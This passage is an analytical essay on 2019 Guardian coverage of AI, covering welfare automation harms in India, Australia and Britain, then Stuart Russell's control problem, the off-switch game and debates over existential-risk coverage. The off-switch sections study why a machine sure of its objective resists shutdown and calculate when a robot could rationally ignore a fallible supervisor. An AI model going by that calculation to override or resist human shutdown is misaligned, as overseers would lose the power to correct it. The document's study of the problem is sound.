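Pilkington called the case of Motka Manjhi, from the Dumka district of Jharkhand in eastern India, the most disturbing in the series. India's Aadhaar system gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints, an iris scan and a photograph. To collect subsidised grain in most of Jharkhand's ration shops, a family needs a ration card linked to an Aadhaar number, and one of its members must put a thumb on a machine that checks the print over the internet. Pilkington wrote that after the machine failed to recognise Manjhi's thumbprint, his rations stopped and he skipped meals and grew thin. He collapsed and died outside his home on 22 May 2019. His family was convinced he had starved.

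Indian reports give a different account of the death. NewsClick's *Jharkhand*, which spells his name Majhi, reported that the family said they had no ration card at all. He had worked at a brick kiln, had found no work since the election period began, and had lived for a fortnight on the fruit of the toddy palm. A local official quoted in eNewsroom's *50-year-old vulnerable tribal allegedly dies of hunger in Jharkhand* said there was "no question of starvation death". The same official claimed that Majhi did have a card, according to The Logical Indian's *Rice Reached After His Death*.

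If the family had no card, a faulty thumbprint could not have cut off its rations. Both Pilkington's article and the later editorial attributed the claim of starvation to the family but presented the failed thumbprint as fact. The conflicting accounts make the thumbprint failure at least as uncertain as the starvation, which matters because the story is about technology only if the thumbprint failed.

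The wider evidence from Jharkhand is stronger than this one case. The Hindu reported that campaigners had documented 20 deaths from hunger and malnutrition between September 2017 and June 2019, and that in 13 of them the family had lost its entitlement because its ration card was not linked to Aadhaar. The state examined 18 cases and denied that hunger was the cause in any of them. But its food minister, Saryu Roy, admitted that an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi, had died because officials deleted her family's unlinked card. He traced the problem to a video conference in March 2017, at which the state's most senior civil servant ordered officials to cancel all unlinked cards.

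The economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) later measured the effects on a much larger scale in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, using randomised and natural experiments. They found that the stricter identity checks reduced corruption, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. In an earlier working paper, they attributed the damage mainly to how officials had managed the change. The Wire reported another of their findings, that about 88 per cent of the deleted cards had belonged to genuine households. The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors argued that the study's summary understated how much harm the scheme had done for how little benefit.

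### Australia's suspensions and robodebt

Australia used one system to stop current welfare payments and a separate one, known as robodebt, to demand repayment of past ones.

*The automated system leaving welfare recipients cut off with nowhere to turn* (October 2019) revealed that automation had led to an extra 1 million stopped payments in 12 months. Jobseekers had to report activities such as appointments through an online dashboard. If the system recorded a missed obligation, it could suspend the payment without a decision by an official, as Alston's report explains. The jobseeker was told of the suspension by text message, email or post and then had to resolve the problem.

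The New Daily (2019) had described one such case that August. A jobseeker named Bennett lost his payments over an appointment, though a text message only hours before had told him it was the following day. More than three weeks later, he was still without money. He said it was at least his sixth unfair suspension in a year. Because one person can be suspended several times, the figure of 1 million suspensions represents a smaller number of people. It also includes suspensions of people who really had missed an appointment.

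Robodebt was the older scandal, which the Guardian had covered since a whistleblower at Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, warned the paper about it in December 2016. The system took a person's annual earnings from the tax office and divided them by 26 to estimate their income in each fortnight. If the person had reported less than that to Centrelink at the time, the system treated the difference as undeclared income.

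Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The system divides her annual income of 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000, by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 would have disqualified her, the system calculates a debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, which she does not owe.

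Averaging someone's pay gives the right answer only if it hardly changes, which is least likely for people who move on and off benefits. Nearly a million people received automated notices telling them to repay the money or prove they did not owe it. The searches went back to 2010, so the proof could be a payslip from a café that had closed years earlier.

The Australian government abandoned the scheme in May 2020, after a court challenge and while a class action was under way. According to Eubanks, it promised to repay 381,000 wrongly issued debts, worth about US$525m, and cancelled others worth US$1.25bn. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later condemned the scheme.

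### Was it the technology?

Pilkington wrote that the change was "powered" by AI, predictive algorithms, risk modelling and biometrics, and that only mathematicians and computer scientists fully understood it. Robodebt fits this description poorly because its calculation, a division by 26, was easy to understand. The Australian suspensions followed a fixed rule about missed obligations, the Illinois notices came from searching old records, and the worst harm in Jharkhand followed an order to cancel cards. Machine learning featured mainly in the council software and the DWP's trials, where the evidence of harm was weakest.

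In most of these cases, then, a better program would not have helped. Someone had decided that a mismatch in the data was enough to demand money or stop payments, and that the claimant should have to prove otherwise. Human Rights Watch (2020) made this point about another British scandal, the program that marked down thousands of school leavers that summer. It went wrong because its designers had deliberately designed it to take into account how each pupil's school had performed in the past.

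Still, the technology contributed to the harm. A clerk who had to examine each Australian file would have noticed that many of the supposed debts made no sense, and could never have sent out nearly a million notices. Automation made it easy to apply a bad rule to everyone at once, and it removed the person who might have objected. Alston also argued that software made contested political choices look "scientific" and neutral. His diagnosis fits the cases better than Pilkington's description of the machines as baffling.

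The Guardian was more careful in its editorial, *The Guardian view on automating poverty* (October 2019), than in its opening article. It acknowledged that technology played a different part in each country and might serve useful purposes. It also asked whether, even if every program worked perfectly, a government should replace staff with computers when it deals with people who are old, disabled or isolated, and who may need someone to talk to as much as they need money. It called for much stronger regulation and closer scrutiny of the DWP's garage.

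### Later findings in Britain

The Guardian repeated its council investigation a year later. Marsh and McIntyre (2020), in *Nearly half of councils in Great Britain use algorithms to help make claims decisions*, found through freedom of information requests that 100 of 229 councils were using or had used such programs. The 2020 figure of 44 per cent is not comparable with the earlier 34 per cent, because the second investigation drew on a smaller group of councils and included systems already abandoned. One council admitted that its algorithm was only 26 per cent accurate in some instances. The company responsible blamed people for entering their information wrongly.

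By the DWP's own account, the work of its garage was more routine than the first reports suggested. The department told the legal reform group JUSTICE that it had deployed 50 automations, all replacing rules-based steps in mundane processes. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* pointed out that this description could cover a wide range of processes and that the public still had very little information about them.

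The concern about the department's machine learning proved better founded. In February 2024 the DWP analysed the fairness of an AI system it used in assessing universal credit cases and found a "statistically significant" disparity in the results, the Big Issue reported. The analysis came to light through a freedom of information request. "Statistically significant" means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and does not indicate how large it was or how many people it hurt. Amnesty International and Big Brother Watch have since published critical reports on the department's use of technology, both citing research from the University of Edinburgh.

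## Stuart Russell and Human Compatible in the Guardian, October 2019

On 18 October 2019, in the same week as the welfare series, the Guardian's science editor, Ian Sample, interviewed Stuart Russell on the paper's Science Weekly podcast about *Human Compatible*, which had come out ten days earlier. The interview dealt with a danger from AI that had not yet hurt anyone. Sample's review, *Human Compatible by Stuart Russell review*, followed on 24 October. His *Best science, nature and ideas books of 2019*, dated 30 November, also covered AI, though the library catalogue's summary of that article does not mention Russell's book.

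Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the classic textbook from which much of the profession learned the subject. According to Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he also co-founded a research centre at Berkeley on the subject of his new book. He had already warned about AI in a 2014 article signed with Stephen Hawking, whom Parkinson had cited in her column on GPT-2. It said that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and, as quoted in Leigh Bureau's *Human Compatible*, "might also be the last".

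Robin Lovelace, a professor of transport data science, recalled in *Human compatible book review* that the podcast had introduced him to Russell's ideas. He went on to read the book, his first on the subject, and gave it five out of five.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

Russell objects to how engineers build AI. They give a machine an objective, and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast, he traced the habit back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take their ends as given. Control engineers do the same when they minimise a "cost function", and statisticians when they minimise a "loss function". Neither control engineering nor statistics deals much with where the function comes from or what to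 do if it is wrong.

A mistaken objective hardly matters in a weak machine, because someone notices the bad result, switches the machine off and corrects the objective. Russell worries about what he calls the control problem, which is how people can keep that power over a machine more capable than they are. Even without a fear of death, a machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can achieve nothing once it is off. Russell sums this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

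Russell's remedy, set out in three principles that Lovelace quotes, is to leave the machine unsure of its objective. Its only aim should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them mainly from how people behave. If someone tries to switch it off, the machine can take this as a sign that it has misjudged what people want. Sample's review made the stronger claim that such a machine would "never object" to being switched off.

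### The off-switch calculation

Russell had worked out the mathematics three years earlier with colleagues at Berkeley. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that tries to do what is best for a person without being sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

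Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. The person knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 6 because the person lets the plan go ahead if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot gains 4 over its next best choice, which equals the expected harm the person prevents (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a person who always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

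The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about whether the action is good. If the person tossed a coin to decide, waiting would be worth 1, half the value of acting, so the robot would do better to act. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown, but at best they produced a machine that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave the robot a reason to leave the switch alone.

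"Never object" goes too far, however, because the robot's reason to defer disappears if it becomes certain or the person judges badly. A robot that is sure its plan is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 10 from waiting for an infallible person to decide. If the person might stop the plan by mistake, acting is the better choice.

Suppose the person supervising the uncertain robot is wrong with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 for good plans allowed, minus 0.4 × *e* × 10 for bad plans allowed, or 6 − 10*e*. That is more than 2, the value of acting without waiting, only if *e* is below 0.4. This limit equals the robot's own estimate of the chance that its plan is bad, as it always does when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot leans towards acting. The robot should therefore defer only to someone less likely to be wrong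 than it is. At 60 per cent confidence it should accept a rather poor supervisor, but at 95 per cent it should ignore anyone who errs more than one time in 20.

People would sometimes want a machine to ignore an attempt to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation lets a machine ignore an adult if it is overconfident or underestimates the adult. Under Russell's third principle, the machine also keeps learning what people want, so its uncertainty should shrink as it learns. The switch matters less if the machine learns the right thing, but if it becomes confident of the wrong thing, it loses its reason to defer just when people need the switch.

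Later work made these conditions more precise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) replaced the original's convenient assumptions about belief and human error with an analysis that covers any pattern of either, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the person's reasoning is limited, the machine leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. This does not show that uncertainty is enough, and the proof also assumes that both sides know what the machine believed at the start, which is unlikely outside a model.

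All of this concerns a machine whose objective is already what is best for people. The theorem doesn't cover how to build one, which is arguably the harder half of the problem.

### Weapons, enfeeblement and the 80-year guess

Sample's review also covered dangers that don't depend on a machine resisting anyone. Two of them, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, are forms of misuse, which the book discusses in a chapter that Library Journal called a "keystone". Making machines uncertain about human preferences does little to prevent misuse, since a weapon can defer perfectly to the person who fires it. Lovelace admired Russell's proposal but thought rogue researchers would remain a risk even if everyone else followed his principles exactly.

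Another danger was gradual enfeeblement, in which people hand over so much work to machines that they forget how to run their own civilisation. A machine could do exactly what everyone asks and still leave them worse off in this way. Russell illustrated the danger with E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), whose characters depend on a machine for everything. He expected the remedy to be cultural rather than technical, as Gilbey noted in a review of *Human Compatible* for Times Higher Education. That remedy is much vaguer than the off-switch theorem. In *AI and forgetting being human*, a review for the Church Times, Vernon quoted Russell's remark that people will need to "become good at being human" and complained that the book gave little sense of what this would involve.

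Russell guessed that human-level AI was about 80 years away, or around 2099. TechTalks' *Human Compatible* (2020) reported that virtually all the leading names in the field also put general AI at least half a century off, but it still thought the warning deserved attention. Russell argued that the distant date did not make it too soon to worry. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody can say in advance how long a solution will take. The comparison is a sound argument for preparing early, but it overstates the evidence, since astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and nobody could predict AI's progress that way.

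His long timescale fit with his low opinion of deep learning, the technique behind GPT-2, in which a program with many layers of adjustable numbers learns from examples. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that deep learning would bring perhaps another decade of progress, but that researchers would "hit a wall" unless they brought back older work on reasoning and knowledge. He said a deep learning system could not read a book and then use what it had learned to design a radio telescope. Systems built largely on deep learning have since become capable of much of the reasoning he thought was missing, so a forecast that assumed researchers would hit this wall should be moved earlier.

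Researchers' forecasts did change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023, produced a combined forecast of even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Russell has also become more urgent. *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026) reported his warning in June 2026 that humanity was in the process of losing control of AI. The warning included no new date to compare with the earlier figure of 80 years.

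### What the critics said

Some researchers doubted that there was anything to control. Lovelace quotes Stanford University's AI100 report, which said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell found this astonishing from people whose field had been trying to build intelligent machines since the 1950s. He wrote that it was as if leading cancer biologists had announced that they had always known there would never be a cure. The comparison shows a tension between the report and the field's ambitions, but it doesn't show that those ambitions can be achieved.

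David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for *Nature* in *Raging robots, hapless humans* (October 2019). He was not persuaded that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. He also objected to one of Russell's examples, a machine that is told to make the oceans less acidic and suffocates humanity in the process, because he saw little intelligence in such a machine.

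Melanie Mitchell made a similar case in the New York Times that month, in *We Shouldn't Be Scared by "Superintelligent A.I."* She argued that general intelligence in people is closely tied to common sense, values and social judgement, and she doubted that a machine could surpass it while remaining as literal-minded as a computer. On this view, the dangerous machine of the thought experiments is a contradiction, because a machine intelligent enough to take over the world would also understand that nobody wanted it to.

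Russell's reply is that a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too. It could know that people object to suffocating and still give their objection no weight, because nothing in its objective refers to it. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, accepted this distinction in his conversation with Russell. He said that what you want and how to get it are logically separate questions, and cited David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and can't choose them.

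Pinker then suggested how reason might lead to decent behaviour after all. Anyone whose interests depend on how others treat them has to persuade those others, and can't do that by insisting that only their own interests count. This argument works reasonably well for people, who need one another, but it is much less reassuring about the case Russell has in mind, a machine so capable that it doesn't need anybody's cooperation.

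Mitchell and Leslie have a stronger case about how such machines would be developed. Today's language models pick up a good deal of common sense from human writing, so the purely literal machine may never be built. But Mitchell and Leslie's objection also assumes that a machine with good judgement about human wishes would be reliably motivated to respect them, which Russell denies. Russell's own proposal has a difficulty too. He told Pinker that people's preferences change as they grow up, and that the study of rational choice has little to offer on how they should change. A machine that learns preferences from behaviour would need to tell a change of mind from a mistake, and one person's wishes from another's, before its uncertainty could have the effect he intends.

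### Distant and present risks in the press

In October 2019 the Guardian put far more work into covering AI's present harms than into covering Russell. Its welfare series was a three-month investigation, while Russell got an interview and a review. Figures for a longer period suggest the same emphasis, though they have some limits.

One computer analysis searched 3,098 articles on AI, published in the Guardian, the New York Times, Wired and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021, for words associated with four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and "information disorder", which includes fake news and deepfakes. Just over half mentioned at least one risk, most often biased data and least often information disorder. Articles about governing AI increased from two in 2012 to 84 in 2019. The Guardian's average tone was nearly neutral at −0.02, between −0.15 for the New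 York Times and 0.32 for Gizmodo, although individual articles varied widely. Hern and Sample were among the few Guardian writers with more than 20 articles.

None of the four categories the software counted was existential risk. Its figures show a good deal about which present harms got attention, but they don't measure how often the Guardian wrote about extinction or loss of control.

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found about 200 in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. Her highlights include a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, but nothing from 2019. This gap is weak evidence of a lack of coverage, because she also has no entry for 2016 or 2021, she was choosing examples for a blog post, and an article about Russell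 could describe his argument at length without using her search phrase.

Before 2019, the larger imbalance in British coverage may have been between companies and everyone else. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of reporting by six mainstream British outlets in 2018. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 per cent of articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives. A third were based on industry sources, nearly twice as many as on academic sources and six times as many as on government sources. Elon Musk appeared in 12 per cent, so the "Musk-backed" headlines about GPT-2 seem to reflect a habit. Left-leaning outlets paid more attention to discrimination, bias and privacy. The welfare investigation and the interview with Russell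 both departed from the industry-led pattern, since neither started from something a company wanted to sell.

Coverage of present harm continued after warnings of extinction became common in 2023. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the harms reported in articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the British articles, 38.0 per cent covered misuse by malicious actors, 36.8 per cent social, economic or environmental harm, and 21.2 per cent discrimination or toxic content. Only 10.8 per cent covered over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, the category closest to what Russell calls enfeeblement, though this was the highest share of any country.

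### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

People argued that distant dangers crowd out present ones well before anyone tested the idea. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one academic said that superintelligence makes for vivid stories, but that being easy to talk about doesn't make it the greatest risk. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disagreed with that editorial, and its title summarizes the argument against waiting for proof, which is that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously.

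Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

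The existential headlines modestly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The equivalent rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Whatever they had read, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and about as serious if they happened.

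One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily have been chance. A real effect of 0.42 points should probably have shown up again.

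Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or". The experiments support this for readers' opinions just after they see a few headlines. But critics who complain of distraction are often concerned about scarcer resources, such as research money, parliamentary time and reporters. A reporter who spends months on Illinois food stamps can't spend the same months on the control problem, even if readers can worry about both.

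Some people who campaign on existential risk complain instead that warnings of extinction get too little attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of them at advocacy groups, argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public engagement. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners have a practical interest in finding messages that work, and a warning can be true even if it doesn't engage people. But if Trippenbach and colleagues are right, a warning like Russell's is more likely to struggle to hold the public's attention than to draw it away from other issues.
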